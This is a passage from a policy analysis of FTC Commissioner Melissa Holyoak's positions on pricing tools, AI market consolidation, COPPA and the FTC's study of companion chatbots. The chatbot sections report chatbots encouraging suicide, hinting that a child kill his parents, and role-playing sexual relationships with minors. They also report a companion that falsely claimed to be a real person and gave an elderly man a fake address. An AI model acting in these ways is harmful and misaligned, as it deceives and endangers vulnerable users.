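Staff published their first findings six months later in "research summaries" (FTC, 2025), based on documents from six of the eight companies. Some of the tools recommended prices for whole stores or groups of stores. Others sorted shoppers into groups or decided which products a shopper would see first. The tools could draw on a shopper's location, past purchases, mouse movements and the items left in an online cart. The six companies had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing retailers and online casinos. Several companies claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed that they increased profit margins by 1 to 4 percent.

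The examples were hypothetical. A pharmacy might leave its regular customers out of a promotion because it expected them to buy anyway. A shop might show a new parent the more expensive baby thermometers first. Staff gave no figure for how often retailers charge two people different prices for the same item, and wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices. Some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices.

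Khan was less careful. In the FTC press release, she said that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". In her next sentence, she said that Americans deserved to know whether firms were charging different people different prices for the same thing. If the agency did not yet know whether this was happening, it lacked the evidence to call it frequent.

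The commissioners voted three to two to release the summaries, and Holyoak joined Ferguson's dissent. Ferguson argued that interim reports were unusual and that "initial observations" were unprecedented. He thought the FTC had a special duty to finish its work before publishing because it can compel companies to hand over documents. He said companies might cooperate less if they feared that the agency would release damaging information before they had produced all their data and discussed it with staff. He also accused the outgoing majority of wanting one more press release before Trump took office.

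Holyoak had made the complaint about timing herself the day before. The commission had voted on more than thirty matters since 1 January, and she called it "wholly improper" for a lame-duck commission to issue, among other things, interim findings from unfinished studies. Her vote for the partnerships report was consistent with this, since staff had finished that study.

Staff provided most of the defense of early publication, in the summaries themselves. They compared the document to an academic preprint or beta software, and said that early release would let researchers respond while the technology was still changing. They also pointed out that the FTC had already published an interim report on pharmacy benefit managers, though Holyoak had dissented from that report.

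Ferguson's point about cooperation is serious, because the agency depends on companies to explain what their documents mean. His complaint about hypothetical examples is weaker. The FTC releases what it learns only in aggregated or anonymized form, to protect trade secrets, so a final report might well have needed invented examples too. Ferguson acknowledged that the statute lets the agency publish portions of its findings "from time to time", so the dispute was about good practice, not legal power.

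Along with the summaries, the FTC had invited consumers and businesses to describe their experience of personalized pricing by 17 April. Bedoya (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, reported that Ferguson, the new chairman, had closed that request and four others by 22 January. This was odd, because Ferguson had complained that the evidence was incomplete. Bedoya blamed him alone. Hughes (2025), in *US FTC's surveillance pricing study remains ongoing, agency lawyer says*, reported that an FTC lawyer said in April that the study was continuing and that a fuller report would come out, he hoped, by the end of the year.

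### How the AI market might consolidate

In *Antitrust and AI*, a keynote in Washington on 3 June, Holyoak (2025) began with the difficulty of saying what market AI is in. A foundation model may compete with a search engine, a photo editor, a lawyer or a therapist. Antitrust agencies know how to analyze a merger of two rivals or a supplier that cuts off a customer, but they have little experience with a product that could both supply and compete with almost every firm in the economy.

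She named seven companies in a "heated race" to build the best model: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. She doubted the market would support so many. A foundation model needs chips, energy and talented engineers, all of them scarce, and a developer must pay for most of them before it sells anything. A company with many customers can spread these costs more widely than a small one.

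Network effects add to the advantage. As more software developers build products on a model, it becomes more useful to customers, and more customers attract more developers. Holyoak also expected models to improve as they gained access to more data. To her knowledge, no company was yet making a profit from foundation models alone. She argued that investors would eventually tire of covering the losses, which would increase the pressure to consolidate. Since models work across languages and borders, the few remaining companies could dominate a world market.

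Holyoak worried most about a strategy that economists call "open early/closed late". A company first offers its model or data cheaply or free, so that other businesses build products on it and help the company become dominant. Once those businesses depend on it, the company restricts access or raises its fees. Holyoak thought the industry was plainly in the open phase, with model developers paying for software kits, tutorials and generous access.

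This strategy is hard to recognize while it is happening because the open phase looks like healthy competition. The losses she describes add to the difficulty, because a company that raises its prices after years of selling below cost may be exploiting captive customers or only trying to break even.

Eighteen months later, her forecast looks half right. The top of the market is narrow. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first three places. But the rest of the field is close behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models on public sale by about three months, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six.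 Downloadable models also limit what a company can gain by releasing open models first and closing later ones, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

Investors have also kept funding AI, buying about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic had made an operating profit in the second quarter of that year but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Holyoak was therefore right about the costs of competing, but the shortage of money that she expected to force companies out has not happened.

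### Why she opposed rules set in advance

Holyoak expected the market to consolidate, but she did not want the government to decide how many competitors there should be, what they should charge or which features they should offer. She thought officials would probably guess wrong, slow down American companies and let a foreign one win. She believed that a company that became the leader by making a better product deserved its position, and that the FTC should watch the market and act if a dominant firm excluded its rivals.

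The lively competition of late 2026 gives some support to Holyoak's patience, but her remedy would not address everything she predicted. She expected fixed costs and network effects to reduce the number of firms even if nobody misbehaved, which would leave an enforcer with no offence to prosecute. The same problem applies to "open early/closed late", since US antitrust law does not generally forbid a company that won its position fairly from raising its prices. If a company did break the law, businesses that had built on its model might close before the case ended. She may have thought this a smaller risk than bad regulation, but she did not compare the two.

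Her forecast also overlapped in part with the "areas to watch" she had rejected in January. Staff had worried that developers would become too dependent on a cloud company to leave, and she had a similar worry about app makers and AI models. She could reasonably hold the staff report to a stricter standard, because it was issued in the agency's name and her speech committed nobody else. Still, staff had contracts and internal documents to work from, while she relied mainly on economic theory and business history.

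### Privacy rules as a barrier to entry

Holyoak was also interested in barriers that governments create. AI developers get training data by copying it from the web, collecting it from users of their other products, hiring people to write it, or buying it. In her April 2025 speech on privacy, she asked how privacy law affects a company's ability to get this data and compete.

Holyoak thought a consent requirement might make competition more even by holding every company to the same standard, or might favor dominant companies because people are more likely to agree when they already know and trust the company asking. She wanted economists to study this, along with the effect of rules that let users move their data between services or require services to work together.

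The second possibility is plausible, particularly if the law also required consent for data copied from the web. A start-up has no practical way to ask everyone who wrote those pages, while a company with a popular email service or social network could at least ask its own users. The size of the advantage would depend on how much that data improves a model, and Holyoak offered no estimate. Following her own advice, she offered a hypothesis and asked for evidence before drawing a conclusion.

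### Agreements that restrict speech

Holyoak was less cautious about speech, and suggested in her statement on the partnerships report that the FTC might later examine whether agreements between cloud companies and AI developers contain terms or design requirements meant to restrict free speech. Platforms can use generative AI to decide which posts to remove or make less visible, and users may never know. She added that some cloud companies had shown a willingness to censor certain viewpoints, and that some had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI.

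Two weeks later, in her speech in Miami, Holyoak set out the legal theories. Consumer protection law may apply if a platform enforces its terms in ways its users could not reasonably expect. Antitrust law may apply if platforms agree on how to moderate, or if advertisers jointly boycott a publication because of its content. She treated moderation as part of a product's quality, and cited a legal treatise's example of macaroni makers who agree to use inferior flour and so stop competing on quality, even if they sell as much macaroni as before. She excluded child sexual abuse material and posts that encourage self-harm from her criticism.

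Part of this fits her call for restraint. She proposed to begin with study, she relied on existing statutes, and she said antitrust cases would still have to meet the usual legal requirements. Antitrust law has also traditionally targeted agreements between competitors, whatever their subject.

Holyoak had objected to the term "surveillance pricing" because it prejudged the question, yet she spoke of "lopsided censorship" by large platforms and called it common knowledge. Much of the support she cited came from reports by Republicans in Congress. The macaroni comparison is also imperfect because everyone in the example agrees that the flour is worse, while users disagree about whether removing a given post improves a platform. Finally, a contract between a cloud company and an AI developer is mainly a deal between supplier and customer, even if the two also compete in AI models, so a theory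 about collusion between rivals only partly covers it.

The First Amendment is a further obstacle. According to ICLE, a law-and-economics research center, the Supreme Court concluded in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that government efforts to change which views platforms carry in their main feeds interfere with protected speech. The FTC can still pursue false promises and genuine collusion, but it has little room to correct a platform's political balance. Holyoak had joined Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, which raised First Amendment concerns about a tool for drafting reviews, but she did not discuss how the amendment would limit an investigation of content moderation.

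Critics see the same problem in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the two remaining commissioners proposed eight months after Holyoak left. Its theory of deception depends on consumers expecting accurate and objective answers. The FTC said Section 5 might override Colorado's AI law because the law appears to force companies to alter their outputs.

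In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argued that Section 5 covers what a company claims about its product, and that the FTC would be using it to dictate how the product answers. They noted that the agency had cited no survey of what consumers expect. ICLE shares the commission's dislike of a patchwork of state laws, but it objected that a deception case needs a specific misleading claim that matters to the customer, and that the major developers already warn users that answers may be wrong. It knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well.

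## Children's safety, COPPA and the study of companion chatbots

Holyoak favored more active enforcement when the consumers were children. She considered them easier to deceive and harm, and in her April 2025 privacy speech she called them "a particularly vulnerable population online". The unfairness test gives this view some legal weight, because a twelve-year-old is much less able than an adult to avoid harm. She still wanted the agency to use the statutes it already had. On 25 September 2024, the day of her Rytr dissent, she gave a talk titled *How Can We Use Existing Law to Protect Children Online?* to an international consumer protection conference (Holyoak, 2024).

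### The cases she praised

One of her examples was NGL Labs, which marketed its anonymous messaging app as using AI to create a "safe space for teens". In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the app was full of cyberbullying and that NGL sent young users fake messages, such as "I know what you did", to play on their insecurities and lure them into buying a subscription. The settlement permanently bars the defendants from marketing anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18.

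Holyoak supported the case against NGL. It fits the rule she applied to products for adults, because NGL allegedly lied about its AI and wrote harmful messages itself. The remedy is broad, since it covers an anonymous app even if NGL runs it honestly. Holyoak objected to a product ban in Rytr, but in that case the FTC could not identify a victim.

In *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy* (Holyoak, 2025), a speech to an FTC workshop on 4 June, she addressed the design of products as well as false claims. She cited the FTC's 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. The agency alleged that Epic had launched the game with no parental controls and with live chat switched on, that its leaders had resisted employees who did not want to put children in contact with strangers, and that young players were bullied and harassed. Epic had to turn voice and text chat off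 by default for children and teenagers.

The Epic complaint met the standard Holyoak set in Rytr, because the FTC alleged injuries that had already happened. But by praising the settlement, she accepted an order that required Epic to configure its product in a particular way.

### COPPA and the 2025 rule

COPPA, which Congress passed in 1998, covers operators of online services directed at children under 13 and other operators who know they are collecting such children's data. They must notify parents and get verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose the data. The FTC writes the detailed rule, which it had last amended in 2013. In January 2025 Holyoak voted to amend it again, as did the other four commissioners, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that welcomed the changes.

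Holyoak had complained that week about last-minute decisions, but she regarded this rule as the result of a bipartisan effort that began in 2019. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025), Trump's freeze on new regulations then delayed publication, and the commission approved the rule again under Ferguson with minor changes. The rule was published on 22 April 2025, and companies had a year to comply with most of it.

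Under the amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (FTC, 2025), a company needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to third parties for purposes that are not integral to its service. It may not keep the data indefinitely, and it must publish how long it keeps the data and meet higher security standards. The rule now covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and facial templates, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025). A chatbot with a voice mode may still use a recording of a child without parental consent, but only to answer the child's request, and the company must delete the recording immediately afterwards.

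In its commentary on the COPPA rule, the FTC wrote that disclosing children's personal information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). A game company that wants to sell recordings of children's voices to an AI developer therefore has to ask parents specifically about the sale. A company that trains its own model on data it has collected still needs parents' consent to use the data, but this passage, which concerns disclosure to third parties, does not require it to ask a second time.

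The commission did not regulate chatbots in the rule. One nonprofit had asked it to cover them as a technique for keeping children online, but the commission found the suggestions on such techniques too few, varied and general to act on. It also dropped a proposed limit on push notifications, which Bloomberg Government's *FTC Finalizes Children's Privacy Rule Minimizing Data Collection* (2025) listed among several retreats from the original plan. The American Civil Liberties Union had argued that the limit conflicted with the text of COPPA, and industry groups had objected on First Amendment grounds. The commission found the statutory argument persuasive and the First Amendment objection partly persuasive. Here the majority showed the kind of attention to statutory limits that Holyoak had accused it of lacking.

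Holyoak said she would have preferred "a different approach to certain amendments", but did not name them. The rule now requires companies to tell parents which third parties receive their children's data, and to ask for consent again after a material change. Ferguson, who also voted for the rule, feared that every new vendor would count as a material change, so companies would keep their existing vendors and newcomers would lose out. Holyoak similarly worried that consent requirements could favor dominant AI companies.

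Ferguson also thought the ban on indefinite retention was badly drafted. Adults might find that a service had erased their childhood diaries and photographs. But if "indefinitely" was meant literally, a company could comply by promising to delete everything within two hundred years.

COPPA's main limit for chatbots is that it protects only children under 13. Many of the young people in the reports that alarmed Holyoak were teenagers, and to protect them the FTC has to rely mostly on Section 5. The agency still made children's data a priority, and Bloomberg Government reported in *FTC Leaders to Prioritize Children's Privacy, US Data Security* (2025) that the agency's leaders had warned companies that hold such data.

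### Parental controls and age checks

Holyoak, a mother of four, called parents the first line of defense. She told the June workshop that her 13-year-old son, who jokingly called some very spicy chips "drugs", had meant to ask his friends if they wanted to do some that night but texted a friend's mother by mistake. She argued that parents know better than any company how much supervision a child needs, and that companies should give them the means to provide it.

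Surveys show that few parents use the parental controls they have. Holyoak thought many parents could not find them or gave up trying to use them. She said controls that a child can easily get around may be worse than none, because they give parents "an illusion of control". In April she had warned against "mere fig leaves" that protect a company from liability for its own design choices.

She therefore wanted safer default settings as well. She said no parent should have to change a setting to keep strangers from contacting a child: "These settings should be the default. Period." The day before, in her antitrust speech, she had opposed letting officials decide which features AI companies should offer. The two positions are compatible if she was only urging companies to act, and she noted that they could do so without a change in the law. The Epic settlement went further because it made the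 defaults mandatory.

Defaults for children only work if a service knows which of its users are children. Holyoak limited her proposal to young users a company already knows about, which leaves out children who gave a false birthday. She was more guarded about age verification, which might identify those children. Utah had recently passed a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. She said such requirements could provide baseline protections but were complicated and might raise "other important concerns", as courts had recognized when blocking them.

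She did not spell out those concerns, but privacy and free speech are the obvious ones. A service has to check everyone, including adults, to find the users who are 15, and an identity document or face scan is sensitive data that can leak. People who want to read or talk anonymously may stay away. One commenter on the COPPA rule asked the FTC to require methods that estimate a user's age while protecting privacy, arguing that verification would require collecting and managing more personal data. The commission said it lacked the evidence to weigh the proposal's benefits and burdens.

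COPPA also makes it harder to check ages. A child's photograph or identity document is personal information, so a company needs parental consent to collect it, even if only to find out whether the user is a child. Ferguson wanted an exception for age checks, provided companies promptly deleted the data. The commission had not proposed one and declined to add it. It did say that a company can learn a user's age from someone other than the child, such as a reliable outside platform, without collecting personal information under the rule. An app store might be such a source, which is an argument for requiring app stores to check ages, as Utah did.

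In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who writes for a technology think tank, rejects age verification as an ineffective idea that legislators have carried over from social media to chatbots. Ambrose prefers transparency, safeguards against documented harms and better parental controls. The low use of parental controls that Holyoak described is a problem for this view. Safeguards that depend on parents will help children least when their parents are busy or absent, and those children may be the most likely to want an artificial friend.

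### How the chatbot study came about

Holyoak's first concern about children's use of AI was the collection of their data. In November 2024 she told an American Bar Association audience that children were using AI products the way earlier generations used the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, to ask questions like "should I go to the dance?" According to Insurance Journal (2024), she wanted to know who was collecting those questions and where the information went, and said the FTC should review what authority it had to find out. In April 2025 she called for a study of AI chatbots that would cover children's safety as well as their privacy. By June she was asking for a 6(b) study of AI companion chatbots in particular, and worried that they might be replacing healthy relationships.

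Holyoak's evidence in June came mainly from newspapers and lawsuits. Chatbots had reportedly told young users how to commit crimes, encouraged suicide and violence, and role-played sexual relationships with them. According to one lawsuit, a chatbot hinted to a child that he should kill his parents for limiting his screen time. The press also reported that employees had warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without doing enough to protect young users.

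These reports give good reason to think such conversations happen, but they don't show how often. Nine months earlier, Holyoak had warned regulators against treating a few vivid stories as typical. She followed her own advice here, using the stories to justify collecting evidence rather than making a rule. Some child advocates had already concluded that minors should not use companion chatbots at all.

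Holyoak said that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 had risen 62% between 2007 and 2021, after staying stable from 2001 to 2007, and urged her audience to pay attention to the correlation with teenagers' heavy screen use. The correlation does not show that screens caused any of the increase. It also has almost no bearing on companion chatbots, because the figures end the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

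### What the FTC asked

On 11 September 2025 the FTC (2025) announced the study, which all three remaining commissioners had approved. The agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the seven recipients represent six corporate groups.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) has 23 numbered items and gave each company 45 days to respond. The companies had to report, month by month and by age group, how many people used their chatbots and for how long. The FTC asked for the 95th percentile as well as the median, which is sensible because the median wouldn't show whether a few children talk to a chatbot for six hours a day. It also asked for each chatbot's revenue by age group, the most popular characters, and any plans to make conversations longer or more frequent.

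On safety, companies had to explain how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, and how common these were with minors. They also had to describe how they tested their chatbots before and after release, and which safeguards they had rejected and why. Other questions covered age limits, parental controls and the use of personal information from conversations. The FTC also demanded documents about employees' concerns, which should let it check the press reports that Holyoak had cited.

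The FTC defined a companion broadly, as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment, so the study includes ChatGPT as well as products sold as virtual friends. The companies' answers should replace anecdotes with figures about use, but they are less likely to settle whether chatbots damage mental health, because companies are handing over research and records they already have. Those records might show that unhappy teenagers use chatbots most, without showing whether the chatbots made them unhappy or they sought out chatbots because they were unhappy. Because the FTC aggregates or anonymizes confidential answers, parents may not learn which company's chatbot behaves worst.

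The study will provide little information about the elderly, because the FTC's order puts everyone aged 25 or over in a single group. US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) urged the FTC in February to examine how companions affect older people. They described a Mr. Wongbandue, who had retired early after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

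### Two statements on one vote

Holyoak began her *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) with the economic promise of AI and the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for faster innovation and fewer regulatory barriers. She committed the FTC to "giving AI the ability to develop and reach its potential". She then turned to the agency's duty to protect consumers, which she called especially important for children. She also wrote that chatbots undoubtedly had potential beneficial uses, including some that people might not yet have recognized.

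A study is an easy way to reconcile these aims, because it takes up a company's time but does not restrict its products. The aims would conflict if the study identified a safeguard that would protect children but slow the product's development. Holyoak did not say which aim should take priority in that case.

*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) opened with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the chatbot told him he did not owe anyone his survival and offered practical help with his plans. Meador also quoted internal Meta guidance, reported by Reuters in August, that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Holyoak mentioned neither, although both had been in the news the previous month. The articles she cited were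 from April and May.

Holyoak had cited the Action Plan to explain why the FTC should give AI companies leeway. Meador cited its statement that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and used it to explain why AI products are hard to predict. He called chatbots "products like any other" and wrote that if later investigations showed violations, the agency "should not hesitate to act". Holyoak referred to enforcement more generally, saying that studies help the FTC do it in an informed way. Neither proposed a new rule, but Meador's two pages probably gave companies more reason to worry.

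### The wait for results

As of early December 2026, the FTC has not published a report from the study. Holyoak had written that she looked forward to reviewing the companies' responses, but she left the agency about nine weeks after it issued the orders. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving, and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years. The FTC had chosen only a few companies because he did not want the report to describe an industry that had since changed.

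California's Assembly passed a chatbot safety bill in the week the study began, as Lennett (2025) notes in *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. By June 2026, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots may interact with minors, and a US Senate committee had unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. AI companies also faced at least 20 wrongful-death cases, and Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI.

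All this activity strengthens the objection that a study delays action on harms the agency already knows about. If a company's own rules allow romantic conversations with children, a regulator hardly needs two years of data to object. Ferguson told MLex that he respected Florida's lawsuit but did not want "to learn about the market through enforcement". He expected the companies' answers to show what consumers believe about chatbots, and therefore which company claims are false. That is a good reason to wait when a claim is ambiguous, but a weak one when a company has promised that its chatbot is safe for teenagers and its own records contradict the promise.

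The FTC can study an industry and investigate companies in it at the same time. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that those investigations were under way by the end of September 2026. The NGL and Epic cases, which Holyoak praised, each depended on what one company had said or how it had designed one product, and the agency could bring a similar case against a chatbot company before the study's report is ready. Holyoak's position in 2024 was less cautious than Ferguson's in 2026, since she had counted enforcement among the ways to learn about AI.
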